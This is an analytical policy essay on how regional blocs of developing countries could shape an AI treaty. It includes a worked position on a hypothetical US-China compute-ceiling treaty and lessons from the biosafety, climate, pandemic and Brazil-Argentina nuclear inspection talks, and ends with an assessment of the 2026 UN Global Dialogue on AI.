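The African Union took a similar approach to working out how international law applies in cyberspace. Mohamed Helal, a legal scholar, prepared a draft, experts from member states reviewed it, and the Union's Peace and Security Council adopted it in January 2024 as a common African position. This process allowed governments that disagree about much else to endorse the same legal text. Agreement was easier than in a bargain because they had to describe the law as they saw it, not decide what to give up.

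A written position can last for decades. In September 2026 Nigeria and South Africa both called for permanent African seats on the Security Council with full powers, although they had taken very different positions on AI. Shettima cited the Ezulwini Consensus, the 2005 African position, which demands two permanent seats, with a veto for as long as the veto exists. That demand has kept African governments united, but it has made compromise difficult, and they still have no permanent seat. A bloc negotiating on AI would have less time, so its ministers should decide at the start which demands they would trade.

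A bloc's internal decision rule deserves as much care as the decision rule in the treaty talks. If every member must agree, a single objector can reduce the position to generalities. If four-fifths of the members can adopt a position, and the others can dissociate themselves from it in writing, the position will usually be more specific. The bloc would then have to say openly how many states it speaks for.

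The spokesperson should serve for the whole negotiation. Many regional organisations change their chair every year, so if the chair were spokesperson, a four-year negotiation would have four lead negotiators. A good candidate country has competent staff and no large AI contract pending with either leading power.

### A worked position on a pacing treaty

Suppose the United States and China circulate a draft treaty that would impose a three-year ban on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. A council of nine states, with permanent seats for the two sponsors, could extend the ban or lower the limit. Inspectors would visit every data centre with more than 10,000 advanced chips. The treaty would take effect once 70 states, including both sponsors, had ratified it.

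An imaginary region of 20 states, with no frontier AI developer, has to respond. Three of its members could host large data centres, four export minerals and one opposes all limits on AI. About 60 states elsewhere are ready to ratify, so the sponsors need at least ten from this region.

The expert paper starts with the ceiling of 10²⁶ operations. A site with 10,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would take about 290 days to reach it. A university cluster with 320 such chips would take almost 25 years, so the ban would not restrict local research even if members' computing capacity grew several times over. But if the council lowered the ceiling to 10²⁴, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft proposes, the cluster would reach it in about 90 days. The experts conclude that the council's power to change the ceiling matters much more to the region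 than the ceiling itself.

Ministers then decide, by the four-fifths rule, to support the ban on three conditions. These are their red lines:

- The council may lower the ceiling only if a majority of its members without a frontier developer agree.
- The ban ends after three years unless the parties vote to renew it.
- The treaty may not restrict training below the ceiling or the civilian use of models already on the market.

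Everything else is open to trade, including the region's own duties.

| Point | Opening demand | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Council seats for the region | Two | One, with a deputy from another member |
| Reports of serious incidents | Full report to all parties within 24 hours | Within 72 hours, without trade secrets |
| Access for regional evaluators | Before release, at their own institute | Before release, at a sponsor's institute |
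| Payment into a fund by each inspected site | 2 per cent of the value of its chips | 1 per cent |
| Notice before inspections in the region | 30 days | 48 hours |

The chips for a site with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion, so a 1 per cent payment would be $30 million, enough to run a 15-person advisory unit for 20 years at $1.5 million a year. The sponsors care most about inspections, because even a short delay could let a company move chips or delete records. The spokesperson could therefore offer early in the talks to accept inspections at 48 hours' notice, in return for the payment and the incident reports.

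The position would answer some of the concerns governments raised in September. Pakistan's fear of gatekeeping is about who controls the limits, and the first red line gives states without frontier developers a veto over stricter limits. Nigeria could tell its public that existing models and ordinary research remain open. South Africa would gain a say in the rules. The DR Congo would gain money and information but nothing for its mineral processing, so it might ask for a separate agreement on that. India would be harder to satisfy because its developers might want to exceed the ceiling within three years. It would probably press for a short ban with a firm end date. A government with Argentina's views would dissociate itself from the position.

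If the sponsors rejected the first red line, the region could withhold its ratifications, and the treaty would not take effect unless ten of its members ratified anyway. The sponsors could respond by lowering the threshold to 60 ratifications before adoption. The region's negotiators should therefore try to fix the threshold early, while they still have allies among other states that want a broad treaty. They should also consider what their countries would lose if the talks failed. If the experts think an uncontrolled race is a serious danger to their own people, ministers may be right to accept a weaker safeguard rather than no treaty at all. They should decide privately before the talks whether they would do so, because a spokesperson who improvises under pressure may concede too early or too late.

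### How blocs split

Brazil and Argentina took opposing positions on AI regulation at the UN. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil said on 22 September that failing to regulate AI and the big technology companies would be an "unforgivable historical omission", according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The next day, President Javier Milei of Argentina promised not to regulate AI preventively. Latin American countries would have to omit limits on developers from a common position if they wanted Argentina to join it.

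Even when its members agree, a bloc can also split because an outside power offers one of them a better deal. Suppose that ten states demand terms worth 8 units to each and think they have an even chance of success, so each can expect 4 from staying in the bloc. To meet the demand, the outside power would have to give up 80. If the bloc can act only unanimously, the outside power can break it by offering a single member 5. If seven members are enough to carry on, it must win over four of them, which takes 20. Each departure also makes success less likely, so the remaining members will accept less to leave. The first few departures therefore matter most.

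Several governments have already made arrangements that could pull them away from a bloc. In December 2025 the DR Congo signed a strategic partnership that gives American investors preferential access to some of its mineral projects, which would make it harder to withhold minerals from the United States. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in February 2026. Pakistan is a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. None of these arrangements obliges a government to oppose limits on AI, but each may bring benefits that Washington or Beijing could withdraw.

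A bloc cannot forbid bilateral investment deals, since poor countries need investment and cannot wait years for a treaty. It can ask members to disclose these deals before ministers approve the mandate, so that its strategy does not rely on bargaining power that a member has already given up. Members can also agree on a few terms that any bilateral deal should include, such as a right to receive incident reports and freedom to vote as they choose in treaty talks. A company or foreign government seeking a site in the region would then face the same terms in each member country, and a member that took the investment would have less reason to leave the bloc.

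## Turning expertise into influence over a treaty text

Even a united bloc can find little of its position in the final treaty. Its delegates have to get their wording into the negotiating draft and defend it until the talks end, often against governments with more staff and more to offer. Wiaterek and colleagues expect regional expertise to give Africa a stronger voice in such talks. Experts could help in six ways.

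| What experts do | How it could change a treaty | Evidence that it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Supply draft text | Other delegations amend the region's wording instead of writing their own | Phrases from an early submission survive |
| Judge technical claims | The delegation can answer a weak reason for refusing a clause | Opponents drop the argument |
| Hold a bloc together | Members who understand a shared text are harder to win over one at a time | No member breaks away at the end |
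| Stay for every session | The team remembers earlier bargains | The same people attend throughout |
| Broker between rivals | Both sides trust one person's account of the other's concerns | Rivals ask for that person |
| Verify compliance | Other parties accept the region's inspectors | The treaty gives those inspectors a role |

Brokering depends heavily on reputation. *Towards a New Climate Alliance* (Dannecker 2025) describes a climate negotiator who joined a small group convened by a conference presidency, although her rank was too low for it. A colleague recalled, "We needed someone who understands and who we can trust." She knew what developed and developing countries wanted and why, and her colleagues knew her from many earlier conversations in an informal forum. These are participants' recollections, but they suggest why a newcomer with the same technical knowledge might not have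 been invited.

It is hard to prove that expertise causes influence. Skilled delegations often also have money, allies or something that others need, and people write more about talks that succeeded. The four cases below are all at least partial successes, so they can show how experts helped, but not how often that help is enough. In the autonomous-weapons talks, even experienced delegations from Brazil and Mexico could not overcome the consensus rule.

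### An African draft in the biosafety talks

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000, regulates trade in living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Its main rule lets a country assess the risks of an organism meant for release into its environment, and refuse it, before the first shipment.

According to *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner, 2000), most countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America lacked the scientists and laws to assess such imports when the talks began in 1996. The main exporters wanted narrow rules that would not disrupt their trade. They later formed the Miami Group, whose members were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay.

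Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, a biologist at Addis Ababa University, had represented Ethiopia in biodiversity negotiations since 1991. At the first biosafety session, the African Group asked his delegation to write a complete draft protocol. Egziabher recalls in *Biosafety negotiations* that African governments then reviewed the draft at a workshop. He later became spokesperson for the Like-Minded Group, which included most developing countries and China.

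*The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety*, a 2003 article-by-article history from the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, lets readers follow the African wording through the talks.

| Subject | African Group's proposals, 1997 | Protocol, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | All living modified organisms and products made from them | All living modified organisms that may harm biodiversity, with exemptions for many medicines and no prior consent for transit or sealed facilities |
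| Illegal shipments | The importing state may destroy them, and all states must punish the trade | The affected state may ask the state of origin to remove or destroy them at its own expense |
| Social and economic effects | A long list of effects to assess, and seven years' notice before export | Importers may consider effects that follow from damage to biodiversity, within their other international obligations |
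| Liability | Rules on compensation for damage | A process to write such rules within four years |

The article on illegal shipments is the clearest sign that the African draft mattered. Before the second session, only the African Group had submitted wording on the subject. In 1998 most developed countries still thought the protocol needed no such article, and several opposed making the state of origin pay for removal, but both the article and the payment rule stayed in the protocol.

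Egziabher's best-documented technical argument was about coverage. The chair's draft of February 1999 excluded medicines for humans and applied only a few articles to organisms in transit or in sealed facilities. The talks collapsed that month and resumed informally in Vienna in September, where most other groups were willing to keep the chair's wording. Egziabher pointed out that the few articles that did apply did not include the one on the Meeting of the Parties, so the parties could never discuss the excluded organisms.

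By his account, delegates then spent a day trying to list which articles should apply to each kind of organism, and the result was too messy to use. The Like-Minded Group proposed a single paragraph that covered all living modified organisms that might do harm and left any exceptions to other articles. Article 4 of the protocol follows that proposal almost word for word.

Falkner is less impressed and calls the changes to coverage "minor concessions". Some observers thought the Like-Minded Group had reopened the subject mainly to gain bargaining power elsewhere. The European Union also wanted strict rules for its own reasons. Its consumers distrusted modified food, and the United States was attacking its import restrictions. World trade talks had collapsed in Seattle two months before the protocol's adoption, and some delegates expected the collapse to help the biosafety negotiations.

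The same negotiators had very different results on different subjects, which makes the effect of expertise easier to judge. They won a broad article on coverage after showing that the alternative was unworkable. They did not obtain the full consent procedure for bulk food and animal feed. These goods made up most of the trade, and exporters would have had to separate modified from ordinary crops at great expense. Good technical arguments seem to have worked best when the other side had little to lose by giving way.

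Egziabher also had to hold the African Group together. He writes that the head of South Africa's delegation kept obstructing the group's meetings, and that many colleagues wanted that delegation to leave the common front. He persuaded them to wait, and South Africa eventually withdrew the official. He says that because critics dismissed the African draft as the work of campaigners, the group had time to unite before anyone tried to divide it.

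People tend to portray themselves favorably in their memoirs, and Egziabher also sat on the committee that reviewed the official history. The evidence about the treaty text is stronger than the evidence about his leadership because the legal foundation that compiled the history relied mainly on official documents.

His long service was both a strength and a risk. He was nearly 60 and had asthma, and during the final days in Cartagena he slept only a couple of hours a night, while the Miami Group changed its negotiator. If he had fallen ill then, his own group would have lost eight years of experience. A regional team needs a deputy who has attended the same sessions.

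### Small islands and the 1.5°C limit

Small island developing states have about 1 per cent of the world's population, and a lack of money and trouble getting visas often weaken their delegations, according to The Conversation's *How COP28 failed the world's small islands*. They still helped put a limit into the 2015 Paris Agreement that many larger countries had resisted.

At the Copenhagen climate conference in 2009, the leading powers settled on limiting warming to 2°C above pre-industrial levels. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) wanted 1.5°C because rising seas threatened some members' survival. A year later in Cancún, governments kept the 2°C limit but agreed to review it between 2013 and 2015 and to consider 1.5°C.

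That review included a Structured Expert Dialogue, in which scientists presented evidence to delegates and answered their questions. Benjamin and Thomas (2016) conclude in *1.5 To Stay Alive?* that the 1.5°C goal resulted mainly from this dialogue, after a long struggle led by AOSIS. At the Bonn talks in June 2015, the alliance's chair, Thoriq Ibrahim of the Maldives, cited a report from the dialogue that called 2°C of warming "much too high" (quoted in Williams College's *AOSIS*).

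Wilkinson and Gmeiner (2025) point out in *Why small, climate-vulnerable island states punch well above their weight* that AOSIS had no fixed budget, permanent secretariat or formal charter. It borrowed much of its expertise. Climate Analytics, a research institute in Berlin, supplied scientific analysis with German public funding, and lawyers from a London foundation had advised the alliance since its early years. The islands therefore gained influence without a permanent regional institute, though the case for local expertise might seem to require one. But they had experienced negotiators of their own who could decide how to use the advice.

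The Paris Agreement commits its parties to hold warming "well below 2°C" and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. *Charting Climate Discourses* (2024), a study of the island coalitions' statements, credits the coalitions with helping to build and spread the 1.5°C norm. The statements can show what the coalitions argued, but they are weaker evidence of why other governments agreed.

The temperature goal also made it into the agreement because the Marshall Islands' foreign minister, Tony de Brum, helped to assemble a coalition that eventually included the European Union and the United States, and because rich countries could promise to "pursue efforts" without immediately making larger emission cuts. In the same package, the United States secured a statement that the agreement's article on climate damage gives no basis for liability or compensation. The islands may have won the temperature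 goal partly through that concession. The scientific evidence did not persuade everyone, since Saudi Arabia continued to resist adopting the dialogue's findings.

The limit has not kept temperatures down as the islands hoped. 2024 was the first calendar year in which the global average temperature was more than 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, although the goal refers to an average over a longer period. The wording has still been useful, because the Paris conference also requested a scientific report on 1.5°C, which appeared in 2018, and in July 2025 the International Court of Justice described 1.5°C as the parties' agreed primary temperature goal. A soft phrase can gain importance when courts and scientists later rely on it, though small islands needed the emission cuts much sooner.

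### Vaccines in return for pathogens

In the talks on the World Health Organization (WHO) Pandemic Agreement, developing countries had samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, which companies need to develop tests, medicines and vaccines. Many outbreaks begin in countries that cannot afford these products. Indonesia had already used its samples as leverage in 2007, when it stopped sharing bird flu samples after an Australian company developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. WHO members responded in 2011 with a system for pandemic influenza, under which companies that receive samples make vaccines or other benefits available.

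African governments entered the new talks in 2022 with recent grievances. Their countries had waited longest for COVID-19 vaccines. When scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant in November 2021, other governments quickly banned flights from southern Africa. African negotiators wanted a binding exchange in which countries would share pathogens quickly and manufacturers would provide a fixed percentage of the resulting products. Several countries with large drug industries preferred more voluntary terms.

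Africa brought expertise to the talks in several ways. Its laboratories could find and sequence new pathogens, which made prompt cooperation more valuable. Its public health agency helped governments coordinate their position. Precious Matsoso, a former head of South Africa's health department, co-chaired the negotiations throughout, while her European counterpart changed. As co-chair she could influence the order of discussion and compromise wording, but she had to serve all the delegations, so it is hard to say how much she advanced African demands.

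The first full draft of the pandemic agreement, in February 2023, proposed giving the WHO 20 per cent of pandemic products, half free and half at affordable prices. The agreement that the World Health Assembly adopted in May 2025 kept the 20 per cent as a target for participating manufacturers, with at least 10 per cent of production donated. Much still depended on which manufacturers would participate and what contracts they would sign.

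Control of pathogen samples and anger over COVID-19 may explain the outcome better than technical skill. The United States also left the negotiations in January 2025, which removed a powerful opponent of binding duties on companies. Expertise and bargaining power are hard to separate here because a country without a sequencing laboratory has less to offer.

The Assembly left the details to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, which it wanted by May 2026. Governments cannot sign the agreement until the Assembly adopts that annex, and it takes effect only after 60 ratifications. Poorer countries were therefore very unlikely to have any enforceable right to vaccines under the agreement by December 2026. The annex also has to deal with genetic sequences. Once a country has published a sequence online, anyone can copy it, so the country's experts need to secure the terms of exchange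 before the next emergency.

### Inspectors from Brazil and Argentina

A regional body can also gain a formal role in checking compliance with a treaty. In the 1980s Brazil and Argentina both had uranium enrichment programmes, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty or accepted international inspection of all its nuclear material. Each had reason to worry about the other's intentions.

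The presidents and nuclear scientists of Brazil and Argentina began visiting each other's sensitive nuclear plants in 1987. In 1991 the two governments created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), based in Rio de Janeiro. The agency sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine sites and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones, where they compare the nuclear material with the operator's records.

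The two countries then signed an agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that took effect in 1994. Both agencies inspect, and the IAEA takes ABACC's work into account but must reach its own conclusions. This avoids some duplicated work without requiring the rest of the world to trust a regional body completely.

ABACC affected another text in 2011. The main nuclear exporters wanted to require buyers of enrichment technology to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, but Brazil and Argentina had not accepted it. The exporters' revised guidelines allow a regional accounting and control arrangement instead for the time being, in wording that closely fits ABACC.

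Technical competence was only part of the reason. Civilian governments had replaced military rule in both countries by 1985, and they wanted closer trade and easier access to foreign technology. Both countries had also joined the exporters' group, which decides by consensus, so either could have blocked a rule it disliked. Even so, ABACC has operated for more than thirty years alongside the IAEA, which is good evidence that a region can train inspectors whose work an international agency will use.

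Brazilian inspectors in Argentina and Argentine inspectors in Brazil were credible because they had every reason to notice missing uranium, not because they were neutral. A regional agency whose members all shared an interest in hiding something would deserve less trust, however well it trained its staff.

### What studies of delegations have found

Case studies cannot show whether larger or more expert delegations usually do better, so several researchers have looked for patterns across many countries. In *Equity and state representations in climate negotiations*, Schroeder, Boykoff and Spiers (2012) studied who attended the annual UN climate conferences. Small developing countries had reduced their delegations, while Brazil, China, India, Mexico, South Africa and the G7 countries other than the United States had enlarged theirs. Schroeder and her colleagues argued that small delegations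 and limited expertise weaken poor countries, especially when sessions run in parallel and continue through the night. The attendance counts do not measure whether countries got what they wanted.

Delegations from poorer countries have since grown a great deal. *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* (Martinez, Hansen and colleagues, 2019) compared the 50 largest delegations at conferences from 2000 to 2014 with those from 2015 to 2018, leaving out host countries. Low-income countries' share rose from 8 to 22 per cent, while high-income countries' share fell from 54 to 30 per cent. Sub-Saharan African countries had an average of 21 of the 50 largest in the later period, up from eight. Some of the added delegates may have come from non-governmental organisations, so the number of people able to negotiate for their governments may have grown less.

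The most direct test of whether size brings success comes from Weiler (2012), in *Determinants of bargaining success in the climate change negotiations*. He interviewed delegates from 58 countries about their positions on eight issues, including emission targets and finance, and compared these with the Cancún Agreements of 2010. Missing answers left 382 of the 464 possible comparisons. He scored each one from 0 to 100:

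success = 100 × (1 − distance from the outcome ÷ greatest possible distance)

If a country's position was 10 units from the outcome and the greatest possible distance was 50, the country would score 80. Weiler then examined which features of a country were associated with higher scores, holding the others constant.

| Feature | Association with the success score |
|---|---|
| Total GDP | More than 30 points between the smallest and largest economies |
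| Vulnerability to climate change | About 16 points between the least and most vulnerable countries |
| Extreme position | A loss of 0.58 to 1.00 points for each point of distance from the average position |
| Delegation size | No significant effect, and a very small estimate |

Delegation size appeared to matter only when Weiler left GDP out of the analysis. Countries with large economies tend to send more people and also do better in negotiations, so size was probably a proxy for economic power. Martinez and colleagues reverse this result, reporting that size had no significant effect when GDP was left out. *Which Countries Send More Delegates To Climate Change Conferences?* (2020) supports Weiler's interpretation, finding that delegation size from 1995 to 2015 reflected a country's resources and its interest in limiting fossil fuels.

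Weiler's strongest result concerns extreme positions, but some of it follows from arithmetic. A compromise usually ends up near the middle, so countries that start far from the middle will usually be far from the outcome. An extreme demand may still move the compromise in the direction a country wants. The score also measures whether a country got what it wanted, whatever the cause, so a silent delegation that happened to agree with everyone else would look very successful.

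Weiler did not measure expertise separately, which is a more serious problem for a government deciding whether to invest in experts. He used delegation size to represent a country's resources inside the negotiations, including skill, so ten people who had followed a subject for years would have counted the same as ten who had arrived last week. His null result is a good reason not to send more people simply to fill seats, but it provides little evidence on whether better preparation helps.

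The political scientist Diana Panke has surveyed and interviewed diplomats at the UN General Assembly and in other organisations. She found that small states, with fewer staff and less money, tend to participate less actively, but can compensate by focusing on a few priorities, working through regional groups and making well-prepared arguments. Her findings support investing in expertise, but they rest partly on diplomats' own judgements of what worked and do not give a comparable estimate of how much expertise changes a treaty's wording.

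Better data on individual delegates are becoming available. Klock and Castro (2022) examined whether smaller and poorer countries make up for their size by sending experienced negotiators or keeping the same people. For *Who sits at the table?*, Tarlea and Castro built a database that follows individuals through 58 UN climate meetings. Researchers could combine such records with measures like Weiler's to test whether a country does better when it keeps the same negotiators. Until they do, the case for continuity rests mainly on histories like Egziabher's.

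### Gains on paper and help from outside

A region can spend years winning treaty language that then changes little. Four years after the Cartagena Protocol's adoption, its liability rules were still only planned. Falkner's *The First Meeting of the Parties to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* describes how the parties met in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004 and set up a working group to propose the rules by 2007. Governments adopted a supplementary protocol on liability in 2010, and it took effect only in 2018. Egziabher, who had helped negotiate the original protocol, was still pressing for its promises to be kept when he turned 80 in February 2020. In his open letter, *Ethiopia, others called upon to respect biosafety law*, he urged his own government to respect the protocol.

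Powerful states can also weaken a treaty text and then not join the treaty. The United States had never ratified the parent convention on biodiversity, so it attended the biosafety talks as an observer. It was still active in the Miami Group, which helped exempt bulk commodities from the full consent procedure. Developing countries therefore accepted weaker rules partly to satisfy the United States, which never joined the protocol.

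Even without the United States as a party, the protocol affects American exporters, who have to deal with its rules when they ship seeds to a party because those rules operate mainly at the importing country's border. The United States, Canada and Argentina had not ratified by the 2004 Kuala Lumpur meeting, so they could object to proposals but had little power over the decisions. The parties agreed on a stronger system for dealing with violations than many had expected. Brazil, which was a party, then took up many of the exporting countries' arguments, leaving the developing countries less united than in the original talks.

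Outside advisers bring a different danger, because opponents can claim that the advisers wrote the text. The Third World Network, a campaigning research organisation based in Malaysia, helped arrange the workshop on the African biosafety draft. The Gaia Foundation in London passed information between African delegations whose telephone links were poor. Some opponents claimed that Greenpeace or the Third World Network had written the draft. Egziabher insists that Africans wrote it, though he acknowledges receiving many comments and says the African Group could not have functioned without its friends.

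When foreigners help a delegation write a draft, what matters is whether the delegation could have refused their advice. Their help alone is no reason to dismiss the draft, especially when rich countries employ outside advisers too. An adviser may care more about a global ban than about the compromise a small country needs, or may lose interest once the campaign has moved on. A delegation can protect itself by having its own lawyer review every proposal, disclosing who paid for the work and keeping a record of what it changed. These precautions will matter for AI because foreign organisations have already written complete draft treaties that a busy ministry could adopt with few changes.

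### What carries over to advanced AI

Early drafting should work at least as well for AI as it did for biosafety, since treaty-making is still at the agenda stage. A region that offers complete, usable wording before the 2027 UN talks could influence the text later negotiators start from.

AI incident reporting is a good subject for such a draft. Ebner, Jamal and colleagues surveyed and interviewed AI governance experts for *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* and found that near-term cooperation was most feasible on incident reporting, capacity-building and a shared classification of risks. None of these requires governments to reveal sensitive technical details or share compute. African or Latin American researchers could write a treaty article requiring developers to report serious failures in every language in which they offer a model. These researchers have evidence for such a requirement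 that many other delegations lack, and the requirement would cost developers much less than a limit on training.

Before they agree on capability thresholds, delegates could also ask for sessions with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI, modelled on the climate talks' Structured Expert Dialogue. The sessions would need a published report and a fixed place in the negotiating timetable, because AOSIS could use that dialogue only after governments had agreed to hold the review. They would also help delegations that have few technical staff.

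Secrecy makes the comparison with climate change much weaker. Climate scientists publish their data and models, so a researcher working for an island government can check a claim about sea levels. In the biosafety talks, Egziabher could refer doubters to articles in the journal *Science*. But before a frontier AI model is released, the best evidence about it usually belongs to the company that built it.

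Companies therefore hold much of the knowledge that a delegation needs to judge the companies' claims. Experts studied by Ebner and colleagues trusted companies least of all the groups involved in AI governance, largely because of their profit motives and lack of transparency. The experts trusted academics and civil society more but thought these groups had too little power to affect decisions. The researchers recommend that talks involve the people who develop the models and rely less on companies' policy staff. This is sensible, provided that delegations bring someone who can question the developers and notice what they leave out.

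Participation can also give a region access to information. Wiaterek and colleagues argue that African experts need places in international AI safety forums to obtain information about risks that others would not volunteer. If important evidence is available only to participants, a region should seek a place for its researchers early, even while their institute is small, rather than wait to enter negotiations until it has built its expertise.

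AI development could also outpace the negotiations. Governments took about four years to negotiate the biosafety protocol and six to move from 2°C in Copenhagen to the Paris wording. If the computation needed for a given level of AI ability kept falling about threefold a year, it would fall by a factor of about 81 (3⁴) during a four-year negotiation. A system that required 10²⁵ operations when talks opened would require about 1.2 × 10²³ when they ended. A delegation could spend four years securing a particular threshold and find that the agreed number no longer covered the systems the delegation feared.

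Its experts would do better to work on the procedure for changing the threshold. They could propose who reviews the evidence, how often, and what happens if members disagree. They should remain available after adoption, since technical annexes and reviews could soon matter more than the original threshold. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol made important decisions after its adoption in 2000, and the parties to an AI treaty would probably need to do so much sooner after adoption.

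Regional inspectors could help verify an AI agreement, but ABACC is only a partial model for them. Nuclear inspectors can check some claims without seeing a plant's most sensitive equipment. In 2004 Brazil hid parts of its centrifuges from IAEA inspectors to protect the design, and the two sides eventually agreed on inspections that kept some of the equipment covered. AI inspectors could similarly count chips and examine electricity use without reading a company's code. This would help them detect a large training run but would not show whether a model is dangerous.

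Brazil and Argentina also had comparable nuclear programmes, so each had something to gain from inspecting the other. In frontier AI, the United States and China come closest to this situation. A region with no frontier developer cannot offer them reciprocal inspections, but it could offer trained inspectors to an international body, particularly if the two powers distrusted each other's staff. Both powers would have to accept those inspectors, and long experience in joint tests would do more to persuade them than a promise of neutrality.

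A government can refuse a foreign AI system for its hospitals much as an importer under the Cartagena Protocol can refuse genetically modified seeds. A small regional team should therefore write its clauses on incident reports and testing so that they would still be useful if the United States or China stayed out of the treaty. Limits on frontier training would not be useful if either stayed out, so the team should accept weaker wording on them to satisfy a major power only if that power makes a credible commitment to join.

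## Checking whether participation was real

After a negotiation, a region's governments and funders will want to know whether its delegates changed the outcome. Organisers usually report attendance, which is easy to count. Influence is harder to establish, because nobody can rerun the talks without those delegates to see whether the outcome would have been different. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) proposes a sensible test for the UN Dialogue: reviewers should ask whether the knowledge of the groups consulted shaped the conclusions.

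### Seven indicators

The table runs from the weakest evidence of influence to the strongest.

| Indicator | What would show it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | Dated letters to each country | The letter may arrive too late for a visa or any preparation |
| Attended | Names, employers and sessions | A delegate may have watched on a screen from another room |
| Spoke | Transcripts with speaking times | Nobody may have replied to a prepared statement |
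| Submitted text | Dated proposals in usable wording | Outside advisers may have written them, or organisers may have ignored them |
| Text adopted | Successive drafts in which the wording appears and stays | Others may have wanted the same words |
| Office held | The powers of the post and the drafts its holder wrote | The post may be ceremonial, and a chair must serve everyone |
| Implementation funded | Money received and staff hired | Donors may relabel old money or choose the projects themselves |

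The order is approximate, since a co-chair who writes the draft can have more influence than a delegation that gets one phrase adopted. But if a region has a long record on the first four indicators and nothing on the last three, there is evidence only that it was present.

Adopted text takes the most work to judge, and a reviewer can do it in four steps:

1. Save the starting text, such as the mandate or the chair's first draft.
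2. List the region's requests, with the date of each.
3. Mark each request as adopted, weakened or missing in the final text.
4. Remove those that the starting text already contained or that a major power also wanted.

Suppose a region made ten requests and the final text contains six of them. If four of those six were already in the starting text and the European Union also demanded the fifth, only one is good evidence of the region's influence. The biosafety article on illegal shipments is good evidence of African influence because it began as an African proposal. The reviewer should also look for clauses that disappeared between drafts, since a delegation's main achievement may be persuading others to delete a harmful sentence.

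### Who came to the first UN Dialogue

Delegations came from 163 countries, 30 fewer than Secretary-General António Guterres claimed. He told the opening session in July 2026 that 193 nations were taking part, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Aneja and Gupta (2026) note in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the United States, the largest AI power, was absent, which left other delegations with no US representatives to persuade.

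Reported attendance ranges from 2,200 to over 4,200. The United Nations' *FAQ* gives over 3,000 participants. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, a co-chair, told reporters on the first day that there were more than 4,000 (United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). Two days later he said 2,200, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200, from more than 170 countries. Some of these figures may count registrations rather than arrivals, and none shows how many people came from each region.

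Many of those who came had little chance to speak. The programme on the United Nations website allotted two hours to the first plenary for governments, enough for 40 three-minute speeches. Hearing all 163 delegations for three minutes each would have taken more than eight hours. Organisers told delegates without a seat to follow the sessions on screens in overflow rooms. Tammsaar later acknowledged criticism that the organisers had not been able to accommodate every member state.

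There appears to be no official count of speakers by region. A researcher could make one from the published statements and transcripts, but would need to check it because software produced the transcripts. The closing session's transcript, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, comes from a recording of four hours and three minutes that the UN later cut by 25 minutes.

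The written record is better. The UN received and published 1,532 submissions. Aneja and Gupta report that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. The two continents have nearly four-fifths of the world's people, so even this share may be low for their population. Asia also includes Japan and the Gulf states, which have plenty of lawyers to write submissions.

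### What survived into the summary

The co-chairs' summary of September 2026 lists four points of convergence, which readers can compare with specific requests that several groups had made. Five civil society coalitions addressed theirs to the co-chairs on 31 July, before the summary was finished. In Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they asked for a precautionary approach to AI, bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance, and a call to cooperate on liability for harm.

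Before the meeting, the Global Digital Justice Forum asked the United Nations to recognise common but differentiated responsibilities as a "ground norm". The South Centre wanted a framework that makes it easier to share benefits. CCIA (2026), an American technology industry association, wanted companies to take part on an equal footing with governments, and wanted the Dialogue to complement other work.

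| Request | Who made it | In the four points of convergence? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Governments, as their first priority | Yes, in two of the four |
| Safety | Most other groups, as their first priority | Partly: risks in general and harm to children |
| Precaution, and bans on some uses | Five civil society coalitions | No |
| Cooperation on liability | The same coalitions | No |
| Common but differentiated responsibilities | Global Digital Justice Forum | No |
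| Benefit-sharing | South Centre | Partly: access to technology and resources |
| Complementing existing forums | Technology industry | Yes |

The most striking result is that neither "safe" nor "safety" appears in the co-chairs' four points, in the text that UN Innovation Network reproduces. One of the meeting's four themes was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", together with interoperability, meaning that different countries' rules can work together. The corresponding point keeps interoperability but doesn't mention safety. The co-chairs' list is thus closer to the priorities of governments than to those of most other groups.

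This does not show that developing countries lost, because many of their governments wanted capacity-building most, and the co-chairs wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone", which goes further than offering them products to use. But this is weak evidence that developing countries influenced the outcome, because the General Assembly had already made capacity-building a theme of the Dialogue in August 2025, before anyone sent a submission. The industry association's success is also weak evidence of influence, because interoperability was already a theme and UN officials had always intended the Dialogue to complement other forums.

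Child protection is the clearest addition to the original themes, and it had powerful sponsors. Guterres proposed a child safety pledge in his opening speech, and Tammsaar was also president of the executive board of UNICEF, the UN children's agency. The four points omit open-source software and open models, which were among the original themes and matter to countries that cannot afford closed systems.

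The omissions can be fairly defended, because a list of convergences can include only what most participants accept, and many governments oppose bans. The full summary is much longer than the list, so a request missing from the list may still have been heard. But negotiators are most likely to start from the list in May 2027.

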